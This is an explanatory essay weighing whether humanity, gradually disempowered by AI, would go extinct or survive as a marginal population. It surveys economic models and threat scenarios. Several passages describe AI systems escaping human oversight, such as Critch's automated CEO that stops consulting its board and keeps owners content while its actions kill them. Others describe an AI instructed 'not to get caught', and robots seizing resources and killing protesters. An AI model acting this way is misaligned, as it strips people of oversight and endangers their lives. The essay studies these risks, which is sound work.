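# Would a gradually disempowered humanity go extinct or persist as a marginal population?

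## What disempowerment means and which outcomes could follow it

Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states as AI systems replace human participation. Writers on the subject usually contrast it with AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control of the world against human wishes, typically in one quick move. After gradual disempowerment, humanity could go extinct or persist as a marginal population, meaning that humans survive with little or no say over the world's resources and direction, however many there are and however comfortably they live. Nobody has observed an economy that runs without human labour, so the evidence for either outcome consists of arguments, economic models, hypothetical scenarios and historical analogies.

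*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is the standard statement of the idea. It begins by explaining why large institutions serve people at all. Economies and governments do a fair job of giving people what they want, partly because people deliberately influence them by voting and choosing what to buy. Firms and states also need human labour and thought, so a state that fails to meet its people's basic needs eventually collapses. This dependence is easy to miss because nobody has seen the world without it. David Duvenaud, one of the co-authors, told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that "life can only get so bad when you're needed". He said Western states have treated people well for two or three centuries because freedom and private property were the best recipe for growth.

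AI could remove the need for people, and Kulveit and colleagues describe how this could happen without malice or a plan. Machines become cheaper or better than people at one task after another, including decision-making and companionship. Anyone who keeps using people falls behind competitors who don't. A state that once taxed wages comes to rely on taxes on AI profits, which leaves it little financial reason to care whether its citizens have a voice. Firms that profit from the change spend some of the money on shaping laws and public opinion, which makes the change harder to reverse. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* describes a late stage in which a company's board overrules its AI systems' advice and the share price plummets because the systems had the better strategy. The AI systems in this account may be doing just what their owners ask, and Kulveit and colleagues conclude that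 making each system faithful to its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent disempowerment.

The historical part of this argument supports a weaker conclusion than it may seem to. Slave owners needed their slaves, but this did not make the slaves' lives tolerable. Kulveit and colleagues grant that institutions which depended on people have seized property, revoked rights and driven people to genocide. They claim only that this dependence set some lower limit on how badly institutions treated people, and that AI could remove that limit.

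By October 2026, the idea of gradual disempowerment had reached the general news. In CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026), one researcher called it "a civilization-scale problem".

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, humans stay well off in absolute terms while their share of wealth and influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet even basic needs, even if the economy as a whole is rich.

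The physicist Max Tegmark illustrates relative disempowerment in *Life 3.0* (2017). He imagines zones of the Earth where only humans live, next to enormous machine zones. The people there have cures for most of today's diseases and live better than most people do now, but the AI systems next door are richer than them by a larger factor than Bill Gates is richer than a homeless beggar. Duvenaud draws a historical parallel with the English aristocracy, which Wiblin quotes in introducing the 80,000 Hours interview. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections. They mostly had no part in the giant new source of wealth that followed, so they lost position, though they came nowhere near famine.

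A cleaner with no savings illustrates the absolute kind. Tegmark describes, in a different context, the cost of an hour of human-level machine work falling in stages from $1 million to $1. If it fell to $1 in every trade, she could charge little more than that for an hour of her own work, perhaps earning $10 for a long day. If food and rent cost her $20 a day, she could not live on her work, however much wealth the machines produced. Her situation depends on prices as much as wages, since $10 might be plenty if machines also made food and housing nearly free.

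### What Kulveit and colleagues claim about extinction

*Gradual Disempowerment* says that disempowerment "could plausibly lead to human extinction or similar outcomes", because it would be global and permanent and because human flourishing takes substantial resources. The paper attaches no probability or date to this, and "similar outcomes" leaves room for futures in which people survive. Elsewhere it adds that with enough disempowerment "even basic self-preservation and sustenance may become unfeasible". 80,000 Hours, summarising the argument, mentions extinction as a possibility "in the extreme case" and says it is very uncertain about how likely any of the scenarios are.

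The stated reason also does not establish the conclusion, because flourishing takes far more resources than staying alive. An economy that leaves people too few resources to flourish may still leave them enough to eat, and anyone predicting extinction has to show that it would not.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues class permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe even if humans survive, because the term covers any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The abstract of their machine-learning conference paper, *Position* (2025), does not mention extinction and identifies permanent disempowerment itself as the catastrophe. Some readers reject that classification. Among the reasons for not worrying, 80,000 Hours lists the view that a disempowered future might be as good as the alternatives or nearly so, and it allows that some versions could look like a utopia run by benevolent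 AI systems.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines extinction as the point at which no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. A catastrophe that killed billions would not count if anyone survived. Even a population too small or scattered to reproduce is not yet extinct, and concluding that it will die out requires further assumptions about biology and the technology still available. Survivors are permanently disempowered, in the paper's terms, when they have lost both meaningful influence over where civilisation is going and every realistic means of regaining it. Heavy dependence on machines does not qualify by itself, nor does an interruption of control that people could later end.

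Sienicki and Sienicki express this with conditional probabilities. Let F be a harmful process involving AI, whether sudden or gradual. Q_bio is the probability that humans avoid extinction given F, and Q_agency is the probability that they keep or recover meaningful influence given F. The chance of extinction is then 1 − Q_bio, and the chance of permanent loss of influence is 1 − Q_agency. They estimate neither, but invented numbers show why the distinction matters. If Q_bio is 0.95 and Q_agency is 0.20, the probability of permanent loss of influence is 80% and that of extinction is 5%, so using the first figure for extinction would overstate the risk sixteenfold. The 80% includes the 5%, because extinct humans have no influence. The remaining 75% is the chance that humans survive but permanently lose meaningful influence.

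The two probabilities also require different evidence. Human populations live all over the planet and vary in how much they depend on infrastructure. Anyone who argues for extinction must therefore explain why adaptation would fail everywhere, and evidence that institutions have stopped answering to people is not enough to show that.

### The range of end states

Discussion often conflates several outcomes between full human control and extinction. The table distinguishes five of them by whether humans lose influence, whether many die and whether all die.

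| End state | Do humans keep influence? | Do many die? | Do all die? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | No | Yes, unless numbers fall through low births alone | Yes |
| Mass death with survivors | Depends on what the survivors can rebuild | Yes | No |
| Poor remnant | No | Possibly, on the way there | No |
| Comfortable dependants | No | No | No |
| Owners living on capital | Some, through their property | Not among the owners | No |

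Mass death is an event that may leave a poor remnant as a lasting condition. A remnant could also form without any disaster, as people gradually move onto land and into work that the machine economy has no use for. Dependants live on what a state or an AI system gives them, while owners live on the returns from shares, land or other capital. These outcomes can coexist. Humanity could survive with owners prospering in one country while people without property go hungry in the next.

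Tegmark's book makes these categories more concrete by describing twelve futures that might follow the race to build advanced AI. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarizes each in a line or two. Most of the relevant ones involve superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. They differ in whether humans survive and who decides that.

Humans disappear in three of Tegmark's twelve scenarios. In the self-destruction scenario, they drive themselves extinct, for example through nuclear war, before anyone builds superintelligence. In the conquerors scenario, AI systems take over and decide on their own to kill everyone, because they judge people to be a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources. In the descendants scenario, AI systems replace humanity gently. A global one-child policy phases people out, each person receives an affectionate robotic child to raise, and the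 last generations feel they are the luckiest ever to have lived. Tegmark remarks that over billions of years these last two scenarios hardly differ except in how the last humans are treated.

In the zookeeper scenario, an all-powerful AI keeps some humans alive, much as people keep pandas. This takes a trivial share of its resources, and the humans get food and safety but occasionally lament their fate. In the protector god scenario, a hidden AI works for human happiness and intervenes only in ways that let people feel in charge of their own destiny. Many of them doubt that it exists. Although they would not describe themselves as a marginal population, they are one by any strict test, because they have a say over the future only as long as the AI allows it.

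In the libertarian utopia, humans survive alongside superintelligent machines because everyone respects private property. People in the mixed zones sell a little land to the machines in exchange for a guaranteed income for themselves and their descendants, while those in the human-only zones have banned sales to non-humans. Tegmark doubts that people would keep this apparent control over their fate. He asks why machines that need nothing from humans would go on respecting human property, and he notes that superintelligent machines could legally persuade owners to give up their land, for instance by offering a parent the cure for a sick child.

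Of the remaining six futures, only the benevolent dictator, an AI that openly runs society with most people's approval, puts a machine in general charge of human lives. In the other five, humans mostly stay in control or nobody builds superintelligence. Tegmark chose the twelve futures to span a wide range, so the number that end well doesn't indicate the odds of a good outcome. He also didn't design them as endings to a gradual process. They do show that people can be comfortable without any control, and that in most of the futures where humans give up control, their survival depends on the choices or restraint of others.

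### Decline without killing

A population can also disappear without anyone harming it. Tegmark points out that people who are educated, entertained and busy tend to have few children, as in Japan and Germany when he was writing. He thinks this could end humanity in a few millennia. He takes a faster version from Marshall Brain's novel *Manna*, in which some people live almost entirely in virtual reality, lose interest in having physical children and die out when their bodies die.

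The arithmetic supports his conclusion, given the premise. A population holds steady at about 2.1 children per woman. At a constant 1.4, each generation is two-thirds the size of the one before, so 8 billion people would fall to one in about 56 generations, or some 1,700 years if a generation lasts 30 years. Under the one-child policy of the descendants scenario, the same fall would take 33 generations, or about a thousand years.

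The premise is the weak point, because it requires low births in every group for all of that time. If 1% of people averaged three children and passed the habit on, they would grow from 80 million to 8 billion in about 13 generations, or 400 years, given enough land and food. Voluntary decline therefore seems more likely to lead to a smaller and different humanity than to none, unless someone with power stops people from having larger families. Tegmark gives examples of that as well. The benevolent dictator limits births for sustainability, which some of its subjects resent. In *Manna*, the authorities put contraceptives in the water of the housing projects where unemployable Americans live, so that the poor die out and leave the rich a larger share of what the robots make. Nobody kills the poor, but they have no more say in the outcome than the victims of the conquerors.

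Apart from decline through low births, the end states differ mainly in how people get food, shelter and energy once nobody needs their work. Owners buy these things, dependants are given them, and everyone else has to grow or scavenge what they can on land that no one else wants. The dispute between extinction and a marginal population is therefore about whether humans could still obtain what they need to live and, if not, whether those in power, human or AI, would provide it.

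## How a loss of influence could end in extinction

The argument that gradual disempowerment could end in extinction has five steps. People lose their wages. Businesses run by AI outbid them for land and energy. Firms stop supplying goods that few humans can still afford. States no longer need their citizens, so they don't intervene. Finally, the machine economy damages the environment until humans can't survive. Kulveit and colleagues supply the first four steps. The fifth comes mainly from stories by Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley.

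Each step can look plausible while the whole chain remains unlikely. If each had a 70% chance of following from the one before, the chance of all five would be 17%. Some writers think extinction is much more likely than that. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, treats gradual disempowerment as the default outcome, even if every AI system does what its user wants. He thinks humans are unlikely to survive it for long because most people "cannot provide outputs that justify the physical inputs to sustain them". He also distinguishes the point when humanity can no longer regain control from the point when people die. He quotes a researcher known as Davidad, who put the first one to five years away and the second ten to twenty, because robots are hard to build. The economy still needs people for physical work until machines can do it.

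### Wages, land and supply chains

In the United States, pay for labour makes up about 60% of GDP and consumer spending about 70%. Kulveit and colleagues use these figures to explain that people can reliably buy a coffee because those who want one earn money to spend on it. If machines did the work, most of that money would stop reaching them unless owners or governments passed it on.

Wages might fall without much warning. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks to zero over a fixed period. Wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. The early rise makes sense because a worker who handles the few remaining human steps in a job becomes more valuable when machines speed up the others. High wages halfway through automation would therefore not show that wages would stay high.

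AI systems might then outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials. Suppose that a hectare yields eight tonnes of wheat a year and a computing firm offers the owner $8,000 a year more than the farmer pays in rent. The farmer can match that only if wheat sells for $1,000 a tonne more. People could be priced out of food this way without anyone wishing them harm. Meanwhile, anything produced mostly by thinking could become very cheap, so Kulveit and colleagues picture people who have plenty of entertainment but cannot afford necessities.

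Supply chains could also fail people who still have some money. A fertiliser plant, for example, needs enough customers to cover its running costs. As humans account for less of total spending, Kulveit and colleagues expect resource-intensive goods to become more expensive, sooner in some places than in others, until some necessities are effectively unavailable. This step seems weaker than the one before it, because a small group of well-off humans is still a market, and machines that can build almost anything could presumably run a small farm or fertiliser plant cheaply.

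Kulveit and colleagues add a third route to absolute disempowerment, in which people no longer have any part in economic decisions. They compare these people to cattle on an industrial farm. Farmers feed their cattle, so this route by itself would make people dependent but would not kill them.

### States that can do without their citizens

A government could step in at any of these points by taxing the machine economy and feeding people. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that anything would force it to. Governments have relied on citizens to pay taxes and to staff the army, the police and the civil service. Soldiers can refuse orders, and a government that harms their families risks a coup. AI could take over these jobs and make it easier to detect unrest and stop it early. Mowshowitz thinks the government's need for taxes protects people less than their ability to strike or rebel and the need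 for somebody to do the work.

In their most extreme case, Kulveit and colleagues describe a state that pursues its own survival, treats people as a nuisance to manage and governs by laws that no human can follow. The passage ends with citizens struggling to keep their autonomy and dignity, with no mention of whether they have enough to eat. The state would contribute to extinction mainly by failing to protect people from the effects of the market.

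Drago and Laine (2025) develop this step furthest in *The Intelligence Curse*. They start from rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend little on taxing their citizens. These states often do worse than others at raising ordinary people's living standards. Drago and Laine argue that governments and companies with AI will be similarly tempted to neglect people, because money spent on schools or salaries will no longer earn them anything. In his own essay of the same name, Drago concludes that powerful actors "won't invest" in their people, who will be unable to sustain themselves.

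Real rentier states give this conclusion mixed support. Kuwait and Qatar live largely on oil and gas, and their citizens get public jobs, free health care and help with housing. So a ruler who doesn't need people's taxes may still provide for them well. The encyclopedia article *Rentier state* gives a common explanation, that the government in effect bribes its citizens with welfare so that they don't demand a say in government.

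That explanation partly restores Drago and Laine's argument. Rulers buy off people who could otherwise cause trouble, and a ruler with machine police would have less trouble to fear. The Gulf states also treat citizens far better than the foreign workers who make up most of Qatar's residents, so a state can choose who benefits from its generosity. On the other hand, these states can afford the payments because revenue per citizen is high, and it could be much higher in an AI economy. The comparison makes neglect plausible but does not show that people would starve, because every rentier state so far has needed human soldiers and officials.

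Drago and Laine don't rest their case on extinction either. When a reader pointed out that *The Intelligence Curse* seemed to avoid the subject, the reply was that the case for action holds even if the risks are catastrophic but short of extinction.

### Why institutions might not correct one another

Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons why the state might fail to restrain the market and public opinion might fail to restrain the state, though people usually expect them to. The first is that influence between institutions can work for or against people. For example, the tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape law and public attitudes.

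A remedy can also move the problem elsewhere. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income. People can then eat, but they depend on the government for their food, and it no longer needs their taxes. If the government later stops caring about them, they have less power to object than they had as workers.

Companies, states and individuals are all under pressure to adopt AI, so none of them is well placed to hold back the others.

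Kulveit and colleagues observe that an ideology that destroys its followers usually disappears with them, which has limited how much harm any ideology could do. AI systems could remove this limit by continuing to spread an anti-human ideology after it had ruined the humans who held it, though this gives no reason to expect such an ideology to arise.

### Critch's production web

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, tells the best-known story of a slow economic path to extinction. The scenario is multipolar, meaning that many AI systems, firms or states compete and none is in charge.

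The story begins with software that helps managers run their companies. The software works so well that it replaces most managers and some chief executives, and companies that don't adopt it fall behind. Highly automated companies in mining, construction, property and utilities start trading mainly with one another. Together with robotic factories, they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. Within a few years, machines replace nearly all the human staff, who leave with generous payments.

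For a while people prosper because the web sells them goods at very low prices. Those prices also make it hard to stop, because courts that judge companies by the benefit to consumers can find no harm. Regulators can't follow what the firms are doing, and board members begin to wonder whether their companies are serving humanity or only placating it. By the time everyone agrees that the web's aims are incompatible with human survival, its facilities are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The web no longer has to please anyone, and it gradually uses up or destroys things that humans need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and the oxygen in the air, until humans can no longer survive.

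Critch then changes the details. In one version, software engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate to keep up, and countries with strict rules loosen them or lose importance. The ending stays the same because competition to produce more drives every version. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that it continues no matter who carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and that person hurries to rejoin them. Repairing or closing one company would therefore not stop the production web, since another would take its place. Critch recommends making AI systems care about human survival and reducing the pressure to compete.

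One reviewer who admired the post was not convinced by the efficiency it assumes. Large firms can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can turn against a company that automates too much.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised a more basic objection in the comments. He asked where a firm would act against its shareholders if its AI systems do what they want. Shareholders want to live, he argued, so their automated chief executive should warn them about the danger and put as much effort into securing food and air as into building factories.

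Critch replied that the damage comes in small steps that each board approves. At first, the automated chief executive checks its decisions with the board. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to stop consulting it. Every board would prefer that all the companies slow down, but they fail to reach a deal, and competition law may make one harder to reach. Christiano answered that Critch was describing misaligned AI. He said alignment research tries to prevent exactly this kind of system, which keeps its owners content from day to day while knowing that its actions will kill them.

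They also disagreed about how much a firm would lose by caring for people. Christiano imagined an investor who saves 95% of income in a world where the average is 99%. He estimated that this investor's share of wealth would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction of income saved, the loss is nearer a third. Either way, the investor would still be thousands of times richer than at the start. Critch accepted that supporting humans would cost little in the long run, but he thought ruthless firms could win early on, before anyone organised to stop them.

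Another commenter doubted that governments would stand by, arguing that a few large powers control most of the world's economy and that truthful AI advisers would warn those powers' leaders that they were about to die. Critch was not persuaded. In 2021 he estimated at least a 10% chance that a race between two or more cultures would end in unintended human extinction this century, and at most about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single AI system.

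Critch's reply explains how boards could lose control of their companies, but it explains less well why companies that still served their owners to any useful degree would let the air run out. The scenario is most convincing if alignment has failed badly or the companies no longer have human owners.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which robots no longer have human owners. People befriend humanoid robots, come to see owning them as slavery, and give them legal rights, including the rights to earn money and hold office. By the 2030s, robots are most of the world's workers, consumers and voters. In more and more regions, solar panels and other machine infrastructure replace farms because they earn more than crops do. Pollution that is harmless to machines also rises in some places. Humans protest, but they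 are outnumbered and poor, and the robots kill those who turn violent. Within a few years of the world giving up farming, most of the remaining humans have died of hunger or other side effects.

Despite those killings, Critch and Tsimerman classify this outcome as unintentional because nobody sets out to destroy humanity. They define omnicide as the death of all or almost all humans. The death of "most remaining humans" would leave some alive, so the scenario is a clearer example of mass death than of extinction.

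### Firms without owners and selection among AI systems

*Ascended Economy?* (Alexander, 2016), an essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, asks whether an economy could lose all its human owners and customers. It starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The company replaces its inventor, workers and chief executive with machines, and an automated investment fund buys it. Eventually it makes batteries only for trucks that carry materials to other automated firms. In Alexander's simplest version, one company turns steel into mining robots and another uses mining robots to produce steel. The two could trade until they had covered everything in steel and robots, even though no human wanted either.

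This would weaken Christiano's objection, because a firm with no human shareholders has none to protect. But Alexander doubts it would happen. The first companies must sell to humans, later ones sell to those companies, and nobody has a reason to pay for a loop that serves no one. Humans should also remain the final owners, since a human had to fund the first firm. He thinks they could drop out only by accident, for example if a hundred layers of companies stood between humans and a mine and each wanted something slightly different from the layer below. He did not expect such an economy in any case, because he thought superintelligence would arrive before it had time to form.

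In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that indifferent AI systems might spread even if most developers wanted kind ones. He argues that natural selection can act on AI systems if they vary, later systems retain features of earlier ones, and some variants spread more than others. Firms already adapt AI to different tasks and copy designs that succeed. Hendrycks imagines one company telling its system never to break the law and another telling its system not to get caught. The second system has more options, so it tends to earn more, and other firms copy it. Since AI systems could go through many generations in minutes, such changes might spread quickly.

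Hendrycks calls the favoured traits selfish, but they don't require a selfish motive. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates his argument, uses the word for any trait that expands AI influence at the expense of humans. An AI system that helps people build a cleverer successor that is harder to understand would count as selfish in this sense.

Hendrycks's argument depends on who selects the AI systems. Farmers bred aggression out of cattle by choosing which animals had calves, and customers could likewise reject AI systems that cheat them. The argument is stronger once people can no longer tell what a system is doing, or once AI systems choose their own successors. Even then, it implies only that AI systems would be indifferent to humans. For that indifference to kill people, the systems would also have to take or spoil something people cannot live without.

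### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that these accounts leave out most of what societies do when a technology threatens them. He mainly criticises Kulveit and colleagues and a similar scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. In both, he argues, every feedback makes the danger worse, and people head towards catastrophe without seriously resisting.

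Jedlička's view has some historical support. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, screenwriters went on strike over AI, and campaigners have held hunger strikes against its development. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union, with its stronger protection for workers, might cope with the disruption better than the United States, while the Chinese government could restrict AI more tightly. He therefore thinks disempowerment is unlikely to spread evenly across the world.

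Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this when they discussed corporate lobbying and AI surveillance. Jedlička replies that they treat conflict as a side issue, but he concedes that a failed uprising can strengthen those in power for decades, and the machine-breakers did lose. His criticism fits Critch's stories less well. In one version of the production web, people ask their governments to shut it down, and the governments find that this would require a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

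If resistance succeeded in just one large country, which kept its farms and kept the machine economy out, humanity would survive there even if people starved elsewhere. Differences in how fast countries automate make this more likely, unless the first to automate can overpower the rest or ruin the environment they share.

### Which steps could kill everyone

Losing wages kills only people who have no savings, land or help from others. Higher prices do not kill anyone who owns enough, and they make landowners richer. A family that farms its own fields pays no rent and can refuse to sell, as long as someone still enforces its title.

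The collapse of supply chains would harm cities most. Many millions might die if fertiliser and fuel stopped arriving, but people who already grow their own food with simple tools would be less exposed. State neglect would leave the poor without help and everyone without protection, though it alone would not take food from people who have it. Together, these four steps could cause an enormous famine. To kill everyone, they would have to reach every owner and every remote farming community, and competitors for resources would have less reason to reach communities on poor land.

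Wealth and distance offer much less protection against a ruined environment. Of Critch's examples, the loss of oxygen looks the least likely to happen by accident. Burning fossil fuels at today's rate would take roughly 30,000 years to use up the oxygen in the air, and the fuel would run out long before that.

Heat is a more serious possibility. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power, while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. A machine economy that used a thousand times as much power as today, from nuclear reactors for example, would add about a sixth to the heat the planet has to shed. That alone would warm it by roughly 10°C, which would make many hot regions deadly but probably leave some cold ones habitable. If power use were ten times higher still, the warming would be about 70°C and nobody could live outdoors. Power use would take more than three centuries to reach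 that level if it grew 3% a year, but less than fourteen years if it doubled every year.

Machines would have their own reason to stop before then, because computers need cooling. But they can tolerate poisoned water and air that would kill a person, so protecting their equipment would not necessarily protect humans. A few people might survive in sealed shelters, as long as the machinery supplying their air and food kept running and nobody took it away.

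## Whether property, income and law could keep humans alive

The decline of working horses is the usual precedent for workers whose jobs machines can do. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom writes that the United States had about 26 million horses in 1915. Carriages and ploughs had made horses more productive, but cars and tractors replaced the animals, and owners sold many to meatpackers. By the early 1950s only 2 million remained. The population later recovered to just under 10 million, mainly because richer Americans could afford to ride for pleasure.

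Bostrom thinks human wages could fall below what a person needs to live, just as the value of horses' work fell below the cost of keeping them. But humans, unlike horses, own capital and can vote for governments that tax owners and support everyone else. Horses survived because people liked them. Humans would depend on similar goodwill from AI systems only if neither property nor government support could keep them alive.

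### How much income humanity needs

For everyone to live, humanity's total income must cover the subsistence cost of the whole population. Let Y be the world's output, s the share that humans receive, N the number of people and c the subsistence cost per person. The condition is sY ≥ Nc. The human share includes wages, returns on property and any benefits that governments pay.

Suppose, for illustration, that world output is $100 trillion a year and keeping one person alive costs $1,000 a year. Keeping 8 billion people alive then takes $8 trillion, or 8% of output. If output grows 100-fold while the human share falls to 1%, humans receive $100 trillion a year, or $12,500 each. Everyone can live well on that if subsistence still costs $1,000. If subsistence has also risen 100-fold, to $100,000, the same income supports only 1 billion people.

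Because ownership would be unequal, those people would mostly be the ones with a lot of property or with a government willing to support them. Even at the lower cost, someone who owned nothing could starve if nobody shared with them.

Extinction would take a much larger fall in income. At $100,000 each, a community of 10,000 people needs $1 billion a year, a ten-millionth of output in this example. Rising prices could therefore kill most of humanity but leave some rich owners alive. For everyone to die, prices would have to rise much further, or somebody would have to take the owners' property.

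### Economists' models of wages

*AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025) uses a standard model to show how wages could fall that far. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means technology that can replace human workers at every task. Output is Y = A·L^a·K^b·W^c, where A is the level of technology, L is labour (human and AI), K is capital, W is land, and the exponents add up to 1. Workers earn what one more worker would add to output. Because the supply of land is fixed, multiplying both labour and capital by n multiplies wages by n^(−c).

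Suppose c is 0.1 and labour and capital grow 1,000-fold. Wages would halve, while the rent on land would rise about 500-fold. A worker's pay would buy half as many goods but rent only a thousandth as much land, which matters to anyone who needs land for food. Doubling A would restore wages but also double rents, so pay would still rent only a thousandth as much land.

Barnett thinks new technology might keep wages up for many years after AGI arrives. He doubts it could do so forever, since even 1% annual growth would multiply productivity by about 10^129 over 30,000 years. Once innovation slows, wages would gradually fall towards the cost of running an AI system, which could be less than the cost of feeding a human. He puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within a century. He doesn't predict mass starvation, because people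 could live on dividends, welfare or charity.

Some economists argue that humans will always have a comparative advantage in something, meaning work where their disadvantage relative to machines is smallest. Barnett agrees, but comparative advantage guarantees only that both sides gain from trade, and a person could gain from a job that still pays too little to buy food.

Other models differ mainly in whether they include scarce resources and whether machines can do every task. Simulations by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh (2024) inspired the wage curve in Kulveit and colleagues. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages collapse when automation makes labour no longer scarce, but they may rise forever if there is always enough harder work that only humans can do.

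Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz had earlier studied resources in fixed supply, such as land. When machines make land more valuable, its owners gain and workers may lose. A government could tax the owners' gain to compensate the workers without reducing the amount of land. In a 2019 paper on artificially intelligent agents, Korinek modelled both humans and AI systems as agents that use resources and supply work. In that model, AI agents can be one another's customers, and humans competing with them for scarce resources can fall below subsistence. *The economics of transformative AI*, a summary of a talk by Korinek, describes an economy that could run "of the machines, by the machines, and for the machines".

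Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) gets a milder result. In his model, a worker's wage settles at the value of the computing power needed to do the same work. If the computers that could replace a nurse would earn $50,000 a year elsewhere, the nurse earns $50,000. Labour's share of income falls towards zero because computing power keeps growing, but average wages stay above their level before AGI. Output grows in proportion to computing power and labour, so the model leaves out the land shortage that drives Barnett's result.

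Barnett's model, Korinek and Suh's model, and Korinek's own model all allow wages to fall below subsistence. Restrepo's model does not allow this for the average worker. None of these models shows that people with other income would starve. Near-term forecasts are much milder. In the most extreme case in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, output in 2030 is 32% higher than it would be without AI, while wages in cognitive jobs are 11.5% lower. Wages in other jobs grow faster than they would without AI.

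People might also keep some jobs because customers want a human. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, considers whether this "relational sector" could stay scarce. The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted in *Superintelligence 17*, a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter, expects the very rich to employ many personal servants. Such jobs would spread money among humans but would not raise humanity's total income unless AI systems were customers too.

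### Savings and pensions

If machines did all the work, nearly all income would go to the owners of capital, who received about 30% of it when Bostrom was writing. He thinks even small savings could grow into fortunes, but people need something to start with, and 30% of people in Denmark and Sweden reported negative wealth.

In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect governments to look after people without savings. They compare future humans to the citizens of Qatar, who make up about 6% of their country's workforce and receive minimum pensions of over $5,700 a month. They calculate that a tenfold rise in output would let the United States lower its retirement age to 18 and pay every adult over $150,000 a year. The three work at Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work as soon as possible. They admit that people without capital might starve. They call this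 risk quite small for citizens of rich democracies, but more than 6 billion people live in other countries.

Bostrom thinks one country could support everyone in the world by spending no larger a share of its income than many countries spend on foreign aid. The United States now produces about $30 trillion a year. If its output grew 100-fold, giving 8 billion people $1,000 each a year would take 0.27% of it, so he is right if subsistence stays cheap. Giving them $100,000 each would take 27%, and voters would be much harder to persuade.

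The roboticist Hans Moravec described a similar arrangement in *Robot* (1999). Governments would tax the robot industries and pay the money out as pensions, gradually lowering the retirement age until people were pensioners from birth. This works as long as humans write the tax laws and robot companies obey them. A state run by AI systems could legally cut the pensions or tax land so heavily that humans had to sell theirs.

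Laws have taken away people's livelihoods before. Parliament passed more than 5,200 enclosure acts between 1604 and 1914, covering about a fifth of England, and many villagers lost the right to graze animals on common land. England's population kept growing, but its farms and factories still needed workers.

### Would AI systems respect human property?

The economist Robin Hanson thinks AI systems would keep property law because they need it among themselves. In *Prefer Law To Values* (2009), he compares living with vastly more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they should care much more about whether the locals obey the law than about whether the locals share their values. If robots deal with humans under the same law they use with one another, he expects humans to live comfortably on their savings.

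His book *The Age of Em* (2016) applies this to an economy of ems, which are software copies of human brains. Humans owned everything the em economy grew from, so they could still hold land, shares and patents. Hanson points out that people today don't kill retirees and take their belongings, partly because this would threaten the legal and financial order everyone relies on. One objection is that young people expect to retire themselves, while ems don't expect to become human. Hanson answers that ems retire too and would be vulnerable in similar ways.

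Hanson calls these humans marginalised. In a 2016 review for Econlib, Bryan Caplan objected that this is a bizarre word for people who might own most of the world's assets. But their comfort might not last. Hanson says in MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson* that the em era may be over in a year or two, because ems typically run a thousand times faster than humans, and that he doesn't know what would follow.

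Secure property also doesn't stop prices from rising. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson accepts that richer beings could outbid people's descendants for things in limited supply, such as houses with a sea view. Richer beings could likewise outbid people who rent farmland.

The more basic objection is that AI systems could simply take what humans own, since humans would be unable to defend it. Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, replies that each AI system would fear that its own property would be taken next. AI systems would also stop investing if theft became normal, which would leave less to buy. Assadi, who works at Mechanize, compares humans to Alaskans. The other 49 states could change the constitution to seize Alaska's wealth, which is about $1 trillion excluding federal property, but they don't, even though each of their residents would gain about $3,000. In AXRP's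 *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he argues for giving AI systems property so that they have a reason to protect everyone's.

The Alaska example is reassuring because Texans can easily imagine losing their own property next, but American law has also protected one group's property and not another's. Under an 1887 law that divided up reservations, Native Americans' land shrank from about 138 million acres to 48 million by 1934, while settlers kept investing and trusting their own titles. AI systems might distinguish just as clearly between machine and human owners. Native Americans did survive, and their population has grown from about 237,000 in the 1900 census to several million, but they could also look for work in the wider economy, which disempowered humans might not be able to do.

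AI systems might even think it right to take human property. Duvenaud described to Wiblin a family living quietly on an acre of land. Everyone else comes to see this as "criminally decadent", because the land and energy that sustain a few human brains could instead run perhaps millions of virtual beings. Scott Alexander's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* raises the more radical possibility that AI changes the world so thoroughly that ordinary property relations lose all meaning.

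### Making trade cheaper than war

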